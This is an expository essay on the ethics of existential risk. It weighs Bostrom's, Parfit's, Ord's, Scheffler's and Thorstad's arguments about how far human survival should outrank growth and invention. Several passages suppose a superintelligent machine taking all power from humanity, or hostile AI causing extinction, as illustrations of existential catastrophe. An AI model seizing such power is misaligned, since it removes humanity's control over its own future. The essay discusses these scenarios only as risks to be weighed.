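# Whether existential risk from technology should outweigh fun, growth and continued technological development

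## What is being weighed against what?

Existential risk from technology is the danger that an invention, such as an engineered virus or a machine far more intelligent than its makers, will kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The research that leads to such inventions also leads to medicines, wealth and enjoyment, and philosophers and economists disagree about how much of the danger, if any, people should accept for these benefits. They disagree partly about facts, especially how likely a catastrophe is, but much of the disagreement is about values: how bad the end of humanity would be, for whom, and whether a world that survived by giving up growth or invention would have lost nearly as much.

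In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired* magazine, Bill Joy (2000), co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote that growth had "largely been a blessing" but that people now had to decide whether its unrestricted pursuit was worth the danger. He proposed giving up the most dangerous lines of research. The article brought this choice to a wide public. Joy followed it with talks at the Aspen Institute's forums and an interview on CNN, and in July 2000 Karin (2000), who directed an American supercomputing partnership, remarked on the "buzz" around it.

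### Existential risk

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted dangers by their scope (how many people they threaten), their intensity (how badly each person would fare) and their probability. Scope is personal, local or global. Intensity is either endurable, meaning people can recover, or terminal, meaning the harm kills them or irreversibly cripples their lives. For example, a car theft is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal, so a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". If that outcome occurs, it is called an existential catastrophe.

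The word "permanently" matters a great deal in Bostrom's scheme. A world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, would count as endurable because humanity could eventually recover, though Bostrom added that endurable does not mean acceptable. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that genocide should count as an existential risk by Bostrom's own wording, since those who commit it want to remove some ways of being human from the earth for ever. Bostrom could answer that even a completed genocide would leave most of humanity's potential intact. The objection has more force against anyone who uses the category to rank what deserves attention, because horrors that fall just outside it then drop far down the list.

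Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* divides existential catastrophes into four classes. It defines them in relation to "technological maturity", the condition of a civilisation that has come close to the greatest feasible productive power and control over nature.

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there, because civilisation collapses for good, levels off, or keeps collapsing and recovering. The 2002 paper imagines a religious or ecological movement that comes to rule the world and uses surveillance or mind control to make itself immune to revolt.
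- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a form that is irremediably bad, or that achieves a tiny part of what was possible. A small group that controlled the first superintelligent machine might impose its own narrow values on everyone.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them.

Only one of these classes requires that everybody die. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) goes further and calls human extinction neither necessary nor sufficient for existential catastrophe. It is not necessary because a machine might take all power from humanity but still preserve the species, as people preserve giant pandas. Nor is it sufficient, since the definition refers to Earth-originating intelligent life, and much of that life's potential would remain if humans died out but left successors whose lives went well.

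### The fears and the goods

The fears in this debate are annihilation, enslavement and involuntary change of values. Enslavement means humanity, or nearly all of it, lives under a power it cannot remove, whether a dictator, a class that owns the machines, or the machines themselves. Bostrom gave permanent enslavement as an example of a terminal harm in his 2002 paper.

Involuntary change of values is less familiar. People, or whoever succeeds them, come to care about different things without anyone having chosen the change on reflection. Joy quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician and murderer known as the Unabomber, in which a kindly elite no longer needs human labour and re-engineers the idle masses until they stop wanting power over their own lives or satisfy that wish through harmless hobbies. In this scenario the masses may be happy, but they are not free. Bostrom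 described how values could change without any manipulator. Digital minds can copy themselves almost instantly, so they can evolve quickly. Those that spend resources on play or other unprofitable pursuits fall behind those that spend everything on competition, and the winners might value nothing that people value now and might not even be conscious.

Existential risk is weighed against fun, economic growth and continued technological development. Fun, in the broad sense, is whatever makes life enjoyable for the person living it, including friendship and absorbing work as well as games. Economic growth is a rise in what a society produces per person, and it is valuable mostly for what the extra income buys, including health and free time. Technological development drives growth in the long run, because a society cannot keep getting richer just by adding more of the same machines. It also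 matters separately when it could provide something that no income can buy today, such as a much longer life.

However, technological development is more than a good to be weighed against existential risk, because ending it also carries such a risk. Permanent stagnation is one of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk, so stopping invention forever to avoid an existential catastrophe would cause one. Bostrom himself concluded that humanity has no chance of escaping existential disaster without technology and some chance with it, even though technology now creates the greatest dangers.

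Half of that claim is true by definition. Someone who thinks a contented farming world lasting a million years would be a fine outcome will deny that it is a disaster, and no estimate of probabilities can settle the disagreement. The other half is causal. An asteroid ten kilometres across would threaten both farmers and engineers, but only the engineers could try to deflect it. The 2002 paper suggests using a rocket carrying a nuclear bomb, so a weapon that endangers civilisation could also save it. Neither half is an argument against a pause, because a ten-year halt to some class of experiments is a delay, and becomes stagnation only if the experiments never resume.

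### Expected value, time, and who counts

Most of the arguments use expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A ticket with a one in a hundred chance of winning £1,000 has an expected value of £10. The probabilities can be estimates rather than observed frequencies, and must be for events that have never happened. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some physicists had worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. This was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because people have to act on the best estimate they have at the time.

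*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, names David Deutsch, Steven Pinker and Tyler Cowen among those who prize technological progress, and warns that a small chance of existential catastrophe can easily outweigh a highly positive expected value. Taken literally, this is a mistake, since an expected value already includes the small chance. The point must be that technology looks good until the calculation includes catastrophe. How easily the total turns negative depends on the value assigned to the loss, which two further choices largely determine.

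The comparison depends partly on how much weight later benefits receive. A discount rate is the yearly rate at which that weight falls. At 3 percent a year, a benefit a century away counts for about a twentieth of the same benefit today, and one life now counts the same as about 2.6 million lives in five hundred years. Economists have an uncontroversial reason to discount money, since later generations will probably be richer and an extra pound will do less for them. That reason does not apply to lives, but the chance that nobody will be alive to benefit is a reason to discount both. A hazard rate is the probability of a catastrophe per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. With a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, humanity has about a 90 percent chance of surviving a century and a 37 percent chance of surviving a millennium. A constant hazard rate therefore works like a discount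 rate of the same size, except that people may be able to lower it.

The other choice is whose benefits and harms to include. On a person-affecting view, as the term is used here, only people who exist now count. Extinction would then be very bad because it would cut short some eight billion lives, but the absence of later generations would not make it worse, because it harms nobody. On an impersonal view, good lives count even if our choices determine whether anyone lives them, so the loss from extinction also includes all the lives that would have followed.

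On the person-affecting view, delay can also count as an existential risk. Bostrom observed that if the desirable future is one that includes as many as possible of the people now alive, then even a smooth transition to a far more advanced civilisation would be an existential risk if it took eighty years, because almost all of them would be dead by then. He left open whether to adopt this definition.

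### Four meanings of "outweigh"

Two people can agree that existential risk outweighs economic growth and mean quite different things. Suppose that a new technology would double everyone's income at once, and that switching it on carried a single 1 percent risk of killing everybody. Without it, ordinary growth would double incomes anyway within a few decades, so the people now alive get nearly all of the gain. Let the rest of their lives be worth 1 unit in total, let the doubling add a tenth of a unit, and let all future generations together be worth 1,000 units. (The figures are invented.)

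If existential risk has absolute priority, no amount of other goods compensates for any added risk. Society would have to reject a technology that multiplied incomes by a thousand if it added a one-in-a-billion risk of existential catastrophe. Philosophers call such an ordering lexical, because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where later letters matter only when the earlier ones are the same. The problem is that growth and fun would then hardly ever affect a decision, since almost everything a society does raises or lowers the risk slightly.

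Dominance in expected value also favours refusing the technology here, but that result depends on the numbers. The expected loss from extinction is 1 percent of 1,001 units, or about 10 units, which is a hundred times the expected gain of about 0.1. The two sides balance at a risk of roughly one in ten thousand, and below that the technology is worth having. A larger future lowers that threshold, which is how Bostrom arrives at "maxipok", his rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

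With a finite exchange rate between survival and income, either can outweigh the other. If we take the person-affecting view and leave out the 1,000 units, accepting has an expected value of 0.99 × 1.1, or 1.089, compared with 1 for refusing. Accepting is therefore better until the risk reaches about 9 percent. This calculation differs from the one under dominance only in the size of the loss.

With a threshold of acceptable risk, people draw a line in advance, refuse everything above it whatever the reward, and below it look only at the benefits. The best-known example comes from the worry that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts a 1959 interview by the writer Pearl Buck with the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project. She reported him as saying that it would be "better to accept the slavery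 of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, which sounds like absolute priority. Yet she also reported that he approved the test once calculations put the odds at slightly less than one in three million. Nautilus gives his threshold as three in a million, nine times higher. The physicist Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, insisted that Buck had misunderstood Compton completely and that there had been no chance whatever of such a fire. The story is therefore poor evidence of what anyone decided in 1945, though it does show how easily a person can profess absolute priority and act on a threshold.

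With the line at three in a million, the income-doubling technology fails by a factor of more than 3,000, and its developers must come back with a safer design. At 1 percent, then, the answers are never, no by a wide margin, yes, and not until the risk falls. Lower risks separate them further:

| Meaning of "outweigh" | Risk of 1 in 100 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 | Risk of 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
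| Absolute priority | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Dominance in expected value (future generations count) | refuse | accept | accept |
| Finite exchange rate (only people now alive count) | accept | accept | accept |
| Threshold of 3 in a million | refuse | refuse | accept |

The dominance row depends on the gain being temporary. If the technology made every life a tenth better for ever, future generations would gain too, and the improvement would outweigh a 1 percent risk of extinction however many of them there were, because 99 percent of 1.1 is more than 1. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses a case of this form against maxipok, in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1 percent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its authoritarian control would make civilisation 5 percent less valuable at all later times.

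To separate the two effects, the paper splits the change in expected value that an action brings into

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b),

where P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, K the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it, x the action and b the baseline. Set the value of the future without the government at 100 and that of a catastrophe at 0. The improved odds of survival are worth 0.01 × 100, or 1. The damage to the surviving future is 1 × (95 − 100), or −5. Maxipok recommends the world government, although it lowers expected value by 4. The 5 percent is a stipulation, and a defender of maxipok can deny that real choices often look like this. But the example allows for an enormous future and still comes out against the safer option, so the size of what is at stake cannot by itself establish that survival comes first. One also has to know whether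 growth, liberty and invention alter how good the long future is or merely how soon it arrives.

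## Why might survival come before every other good?

*Ethics of existential risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces one of the earliest arguments for putting survival first to the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

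Counting only deaths supports the majority's ranking. With eight billion people alive, the 99 percent war kills 7.92 billion, and total war kills only 80 million more. Parfit reached the opposite ranking by considering the future. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history lasted a day, he wrote, what has happened so far would take up a fraction of a second (about half a second for six thousand years). If the survivors of the 99 percent war recovered, they could have descendants for the rest of that history. If they could never rebuild, their war would also be an existential catastrophe, through permanent stagnation, and the difference between the two wars would be much smaller.

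Parfit thought two groups would share his view. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would say that extinction prevents nearly all possible happiness. People in the second group see little value in the sum itself and care about what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods" (the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world). They would object to extinction because the highest achievements in these areas are still to come. Parfit's favourite example was non-religious ethics, which he said many people had studied systematically only since the 1960s. The appeal to ideal goods probably gives survival less priority than the appeal to happiness does. If only the highest achievements matter and humanity reaches them within ten thousand years, the next hundred million years add little.

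Both groups hold that extinction is worse than the deaths it involves, which Torres (2025) calls a further-loss view in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*. On equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as the harm done to people in the course of dying out. On pro-extinctionist views, the end of humanity would be an improvement.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

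In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated the size of the future that Parfit had described. He started with an apparent argument for settling space quickly. Stars give off energy that nobody uses. An advanced civilisation could support people with that energy, so every year of delay means good lives that are never lived.

To estimate the loss, Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. He used one estimate that a planet-sized computer powered by a single star could perform 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ or fewer, so each star could power about 10²⁵ simulated people. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, he also made an estimate that assumed 10¹⁰ biological humans around each star.

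| | Simulated people | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| People per star | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| People alive at one time | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Hundred-year lives lost per century of delay | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | about 3 × 10²⁸ | about 3 × 10¹³ |

The last row comes from dividing by the 3.2 billion seconds in a century. Bostrom rounded the simulated figure up to 10²⁹, and later in the paper he wrote "more than" 10²⁹, which overstates it about threefold. This doesn't affect his argument, which depends only on the numbers being huge. He also didn't use a published estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives per century, because it assumed people could use energy sources far beyond the reach of any known technology.

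Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk matters far more than settling space sooner, even though the calculation so far implies that bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity could hope to do. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can realistically cause or prevent last years or decades. A delay would therefore lose only a small fraction of the future, while an existential catastrophe would lose nearly all of it. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

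The paper does not show the working for that figure, but it is short. Let p be the probability that humanity succeeds in settling space, V the value of each year afterwards, and T the number of years available. Suppose that waiting D years raises p by one percentage point. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as

(p + 0.01) × V × (T − D) > p × V × T,

which simplifies to D < 0.01 × T / (p + 0.01).

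If T is a billion years and the delay raises the chance of success from 99 to 100 percent, the limit is exactly 10 million years. If the chance rises from 50 to 51 percent, the limit is about 19.6 million years, because the years lost to delay are worth less when humanity may never see them. T is probably more than a billion years, so "over 10 million" is a cautious figure on Bostrom's assumptions.

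V drops out of the inequality, so the result depends on how long the future is compared with the delay. It is the same whether each century holds 10³⁸ lives or 10²³, and humanity need not leave the Earth. Parfit's billion habitable years would give the same limit, provided that each year is about as good as the next and the delay does not change how good the later years are.

Suppose a research programme would bring an advanced civilisation forward by one year but add a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. If humanity could otherwise expect a billion-year future, the programme would gain one year and lose, in expectation, a thousand. It would break even only if the added risk were about one in a billion. Few people who work on a powerful new technology could honestly claim to know its dangers that precisely.

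The number of lives matters when survival competes with something other than speed, such as relieving poverty today. If 10²³ biological people were alive at any time for the next billion years, each living a hundred years, the future would contain 10³⁰ lives. Reducing extinction risk by one part in 10¹⁵ would save 10¹⁵ lives in expectation, more than a hundred thousand times the number of people now alive. No present benefit could match that, though many critics doubt that anyone should act on so large an estimate of the future.

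This calculation includes fun and growth. Bostrom assumed that future lives would be worth living, and he noted that their value could include flourishing, meaningful relationships and aesthetic appreciation as well as pleasure. The argument requires only that value adds up across people and that a good counts the same whenever it occurs, and he thought both conditions could be loosened somewhat. Survival comes first on this view because most of the enjoyment there will ever be is still to come. *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the phrase, points out that later writers often use Bostrom's title for what extinction would destroy. Strictly, it refers to what is lost through delay, which Bostrom introduced to show how small that loss is compared with the loss from extinction.

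### A rule for impartial altruists

Bostrom wrote in 2003 that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians. He later addressed a wider group with a rule called maxipok. As *Beyond Existential Risk* states it, anyone "pursuing the impartial good" should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

Maxipok applies only to efforts to do impartial good, so many choices fall outside it. Someone acts impartially when she gives no extra weight to her own interests, her family or her country. A mother who takes her children to the cinema is not violating maxipok, because she is not trying to do the most impartial good. If she wants to give away £1,000 with that aim, then under maxipok she should spend it wherever it most reduces existential risk. Governments are harder to place, since they have special duties to their own citizens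 and some duties to everyone else. Maxipok gives survival priority among altruistic aims, though not absolute priority, and leaves open how much of a life or a public budget should go to altruism.

Even among utilitarians, Bostrom made an exception for those who hold a person-affecting view. His version of the view included future people as well as those alive now. However, almost any action that changes the future also changes which people are born, so in practice only people now alive can gain or lose. If none of them will live to see space settled, extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion people alive in 2003, or 240 billion years of life in total. Bostrom placed that loss "in the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. On this view, preventing extinction would be very important but would not automatically come before everything else.

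Bostrom then considered whether some people now alive might live long enough to benefit from a far more advanced civilisation, perhaps because doctors learn to reverse ageing. He thought it overconfident to put the chance below about 1 percent. If such a life could last billions of subjective years and each further year were worth as much as the one before, even a 1 percent chance would have enormous expected value. Extinction would destroy that chance, but so would dying of old age before the technology arrived. A utilitarian who counts everybody should always choose safety over speed when the two conflict, but one who counts only existing people has to balance them. Bostrom took up that problem again in 2026.

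### Grounds that do not count future lives

Many people think extinction would be uniquely terrible, even though they don't believe that adding more happy people makes the world better. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. The main difference is that others will outlive them. This raises the question of why that difference should matter so much, if not because of the number of lives to come.

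Johann Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2017) contrasts two answers. One is that we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to something with final value is to sustain it. People already think this way about natural wonders and great works of art. Someone who values the Great Barrier Reef wants it to last, but does not think its value obliges anyone to build more reefs.

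Frick's second answer appeals to people who accept the intuition of neutrality, that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. John Broome has objected that this neutrality is "greedy" because it can cancel out other goods and harms. Suppose that preventing an extinction saves eight billion people and allows trillions more to be born. It is hard to believe that this outcome might not be better than extinction, but that could follow if worlds with and without the extra trillions are too different to rank. If humanity itself has final value, there is a reason to preserve it that does not depend on how we value births.

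On Frick's account, the difference between a war that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone is special, as Parfit believed, because humanity survives only the first. To agree that this difference is also *much* greater than the difference between peace and the first war, one would have to think humanity's final value far exceeds the value of 7.92 billion lives. Comparisons with art and nature do not support that, since nobody would let a city burn to save a cathedral. Humanity's final value also has little to do with numbers, since a million people living well might sustain humanity as fully as a trillion would. This value is a strong reason to accept slower growth in return for a real reduction in risk, but it does not establish how much growth to give up for a given reduction, and it certainly does not show that reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a ten-million-year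 delay.

*'Humanity'*, a paper on the concept, observes that Frick also leaves open what humanity's survival consists in. It adds that most people do not use the word "humanity" to mean simply all the humans now living. If humanity is a biological species, replacing it with digital successors would destroy what has final value. If it is a continuing culture or a way of being rational, successors might carry it on. Bostrom's calculation can include the successors in either case, provided that their lives go well.

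In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord drew on several moral traditions. He considered the loss of humanity's future the most important reason to care about existential risk, but he also gave reasons that someone could accept without this argument from scale.

One argument is based on what we owe the past. Ord observes that people could never make even a crude iron shovel if each generation had to learn everything afresh. Earlier generations handed on what they knew and kept the world habitable, and the present generation can repay them only by doing the same for its successors. Extinction would therefore be a kind of betrayal as well as a loss. This duty is serious, but it does not grow with the length of the future, and it requires handing on more than bare existence. Invention is part of the inheritance too, so a generation that survived by abandoning it for ever would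 also fail in this duty.

Ord also treats humanity as a single agent with a character of its own. On this view, humanity is imprudent and impatient when one generation risks the whole future for its own benefit. He allows that these civilisational virtues may have moral weight in themselves, or may simply be a useful way to diagnose our weaknesses. They add a new reason to survive only if they have weight in themselves, and even then they count against recklessness without requiring that survival come before everything. A prudent person wears a seat belt but still drives to see her friends, and never leaving the house would be a different vice. Virtue can therefore justify far more caution than humanity now shows, but it can't settle whether a one-in-a-million risk is too high.

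The remaining argument is about cosmic significance. If there is no other intelligent life, humanity may be the only part of the universe that can understand the universe, and the only one able to protect other life on Earth from harm. This could support giving survival a very strong priority, since nothing anywhere could make up for the loss. But nobody knows whether other intelligent life exists. If the galaxy contains thousands of civilisations, the end of humanity would still be a tragedy for other reasons, but there would be others to understand the universe.

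A reviewer of the book in Australian Book Review complains that Ord's argument risks the conclusion that people should abandon all their present concerns for the sake of a distant future, although Ord denies that this follows. The reviewer also says that the focus on existential risk distracts from disasters that fall short of extinction. For example, Ord thinks even 20°C of warming would probably not cause extinction, though he calls it an "unparalleled human and environmental tragedy". The complaint has force against an argument that multiplies a small probability by 10³⁰ lives, but much less against arguments from duties to the past or civilisational virtues, which also give reasons not to ruin the climate.

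In his lectures *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asked his audience to imagine living a normal lifespan while knowing that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after their deaths. (By "afterlife" he means the survival of other people after one's own death.) He thought most people would feel profound dismay. Few would be indifferent on the grounds that they would already be dead, and few would weigh the end of love and creativity against the end of torture and oppression. This reaction suggests that people now value more than their own experiences and want what they treasure to last.

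Knowing about the asteroid would also change what people did beforehand. Scheffler's main example is the search for a cure for cancer. Success may be a long way off, and even an immediate cure would help people for only a short time. Other projects whose success is distant or whose benefits would be cut short would also lose much of their point. These include much science and technology, political reform, and the building of houses and infrastructure. People would see less reason to work on them, would care less how they turned out, and might stop believing they were worthwhile. The effect on art and scholarship is less clear, since their audiences would survive for a while.

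A society that endangers its own survival to speed up medical research also risks losing most of the reason for doing that research. Pleasure may depend on survival too. In a variant that Scheffler took from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early but no more children are born. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout on the lectures (2019) describes how people in the novel lose interest even in food, sex and nature. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* suggests that demoralisation might extend to simple pleasures enjoyed only for their own sake. If this is right, people would have less fun once they stopped expecting humanity to survive.

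The evidence for this is thin, as Scheffler admits. He calls his claims conjectures, does not suggest that everyone would react alike, and sets aside people who believe in a life after death. The novel he draws on illustrates a reaction vividly, but it is not evidence of how common that reaction would be. His asteroid is also certain to arrive, whereas real choices involve probabilities. People have lived with nuclear weapons since 1945 and still start long-term projects, such as planting orchards. A 1 percent risk of extinction might worry them without making those projects pointless.

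This argument therefore gives strong priority to humanity's survival in the short term but limited priority to its survival in the long term. Most of the projects Scheffler describes need humanity to last a few more generations or centuries, and few cancer researchers would resign if they learned that humanity would end in a million years. Scheffler also mentions the view that human existence has so much impersonal value that any outcome in which humanity survives is better than every outcome in which it doesn't, but he does not find this view very plausible.

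The philosopher Toby Handfield goes further, arguing that the main reasons for prolonging the species are partial ones, which come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. Impartial reasons may also favour survival for now, but he expects them eventually to favour a quicker end. If he is right, our descendants could face a conflict between impartial morality and their own reasons to go on, such as children and unfinished work, which people also have today. An impartial altruist could then no longer assume that survival comes first.

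## Does the priority hold if the future is short, discounted or uncertain?

Bostrom judged that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because he assumed that humanity would last at least another billion years if it survived its dangers. But anyone who thinks catastrophe is likely this century needs a reason to expect it to be less likely in later centuries. If it stays as likely, humanity will almost certainly die out before most of those billion years have passed, whatever people do now.

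### A future with constant risk

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, worked out what follows from this thought, using a simple model that he credits to Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity gets the value of a century only if it survives to the end of it. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

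v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At an existential risk of 20 percent per century, close to Ord's estimate of one in six by 2100, an endless series of centuries is worth only as much as four centuries that are certain to happen. At a risk of 0.1 percent per century, it is worth as much as 999.

Suppose people can cut this century's risk by a fraction f but cannot affect any later century. If humanity reaches the end of this century, it has gained v and still has a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which together come to v/r. The cut raises the chance of getting that far by fr, so the gain is

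fr × v/r = fv,

and r has dropped out. With r at 20 percent, survival to the end of the century is worth 5v and has a probability of 80 percent, which is where the 4v comes from. Removing all of this century's risk raises the total to 5v, a gain of v. With r at 2 percent, removing all of it raises the total from 49v to 50v, which is again a gain of v. A higher risk leaves more danger to remove, but it also leaves a shorter future to save by removing it, and the two effects cancel exactly.

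The result is even less favorable to pessimists when risk reduction is measured in percentage points. Lowering this century's risk by one point gains 0.5v if the risk is 2 percent per century, but only 0.05v if it is 20 percent. Bostrom valued a one-point reduction at over ten million years, but a pessimist who accepts this model and the 20 percent estimate should value it at five years.

These are still large gains by ordinary standards. If ten billion people are alive at any time, v is a trillion years of human life, and cutting this century's risk by a hundredth of its size is worth ten billion years. But no reduction in this century's risk can be worth more than v. A project that cut the risk by a trillionth of its size would do about as much good as giving one person one extra year, and Thorstad notes that lifting several people out of poverty might do more.

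Later centuries may hold more people with better lives, so Thorstad let the value of a century grow with time. Cubic growth would describe a civilisation that settles space in every direction at a steady speed, since the volume it fills grows with the cube of time. The table gives the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth of its size.

| Growth in the value of a century | Risk of 20 percent | Risk of 2 percent | Risk of 0.2 percent |
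|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75 million v |

Growth makes the stakes enormous again, but mainly for people who think the risk is low. Assuming that action today could lower the risk in every future century doesn't help the pessimist's case much either. If the risk is 20 percent per century, cutting it by a tenth in every century gains five-ninths of v, and cutting it by nine-tenths gains 45v.

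### The time of perils

A pessimist can still hold that the stakes are large by arguing that the risk will fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. On this hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the present period.

Let the dangerous period last N centuries, including this one, and let S be the value of the safe future that follows. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f then gains

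fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S.

The first term is the gain during the dangerous period and is always less than fv. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by what safety is worth, and it is limited only by the size of S. The gains below are for r at 20 percent and f at a tenth.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
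| 1 in 1,000 | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 1 in 10,000 | 160v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

The dangerous period must therefore be short and the later risk tiny. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever he does and would be wiser to enjoy the time he has. For the expected future to last a billion years, the later risk must fall to about one in ten million per century. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries, the gain is then about 160,000v.

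Thorstad thinks there is little support for the hypothesis that existential risk will fall. Pessimists say the risk is high because technology has given people new means of destruction. Future technology will be more powerful still, so their own reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. They need some reason to expect it to fall instead.

Sagan and Ord both hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad complains that neither explains how wisdom would cut the risk 2,000-fold, from 20 percent to one in 10,000. He considers some of the virtues Ord has in mind. Political unity would make a government answer for all of humanity instead of one country. But many countries already hold 5 percent of the world's people, so unity would make safety at most twenty times as important to their governments. More patient institutions might help too, though voters would probably vote out a government far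 more patient than they are.

Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk over the next century at about one in 10,000, less than a thousandth of the total risk he estimates. Most of that total comes from engineered diseases and hostile AI, and a disease or machine that could kill everyone on Earth could probably reach Mars. Settlements many light years away might give better protection, but only after many millennia. Thorstad also doubts Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument that richer societies will buy ever more safety.

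He deliberately leaves out the argument that a well-designed AI might take control of civilisation and manage all the other risks. This is a large omission, since many of his opponents rely on that argument. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that superintelligent AI is a transition risk, which comes from moving from one technological condition to another. Nuclear war is a state risk, which recurs every year that people keep the weapons. Humanity may only have to survive the arrival of superintelligence once, or never if such machines turn out to be impossible. In a model with constant risk, this single trial recurs for ever. The reply puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 percent, a figure its writer conceded, when challenged, was a subjective judgement.

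Even a small chance of lasting safety greatly raises the value of surviving this century. Suppose that surviving it gives humanity a 5 percent chance of a billion safe years, and that otherwise the risk stays at 20 percent per century. Survival is then worth about 500,000v, compared with 5v in the simple model. A commenter on the forum post *The discount rate is not zero* concludes that the constant-risk argument works only for someone more than 99 percent sure that humanity will never reach a stable, safe condition.

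Replying to a similar point in a forum discussion, Thorstad conceded that on many assumptions a one-in-a-million chance of lasting safety is enough to make the stakes astronomical. But he doubted that people are justified in assigning even that probability. Under the hypothesis, risk was moderate for a long time, has recently risen, and will soon fall almost to zero and stay there forever. Few quantities in nature behave like that, and without a positive argument he would put the probability below one in a million and perhaps below one in a billion. At one in a million, the chance of a billion safe years on Earth adds only 10v to the value of surviving this century.

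He also insisted that safety must last. If the risk fell to zero but returned to 20 percent for one century in every thousand, humanity could expect about 5,000 centuries, compared with the ten million in a billion years. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* calls this kind of pattern the Great Filters Hypothesis and regards it as more plausible than a single time of perils, because it allows for several dangerous periods. If it is right, getting through the dangers of AI and engineered disease would be worth a lot, but far less than securing a billion years.

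Thorstad seems right that none of the arguments he examines makes lasting safety likely. But his conclusion requires lasting safety to be extremely unlikely, and the weakness of those arguments doesn't establish that. He reaches a probability of lasting safety as low as one in a million only by leaving AI aside. Still, the astronomical argument now depends on a forecast about the far future as well as on how much is at stake.

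### Errors in counting future lives

Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) examines specific published calculations. In one of them, Bostrom supposed that a billion people would be living on Earth at any time for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives.

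Thorstad replies that this mixes up two kinds of risk. Cumulative risk is the chance of a catastrophe at any time in a billion years, while period risk is the chance in a single century. Humanity has even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years only if the risk in every century stays below about two in a million. So the supposedly tiny reduction requires a risk around a hundred thousand times lower than many longtermists think it is today, and later generations must keep it there. But this criticism assumes that the risk is constant. If there is a fair chance of lasting safety after this century, a small cut in this century's risk raises the chance of surviving a billion years by nearly the amount Bostrom gave, multiplied by the chance of lasting safety.

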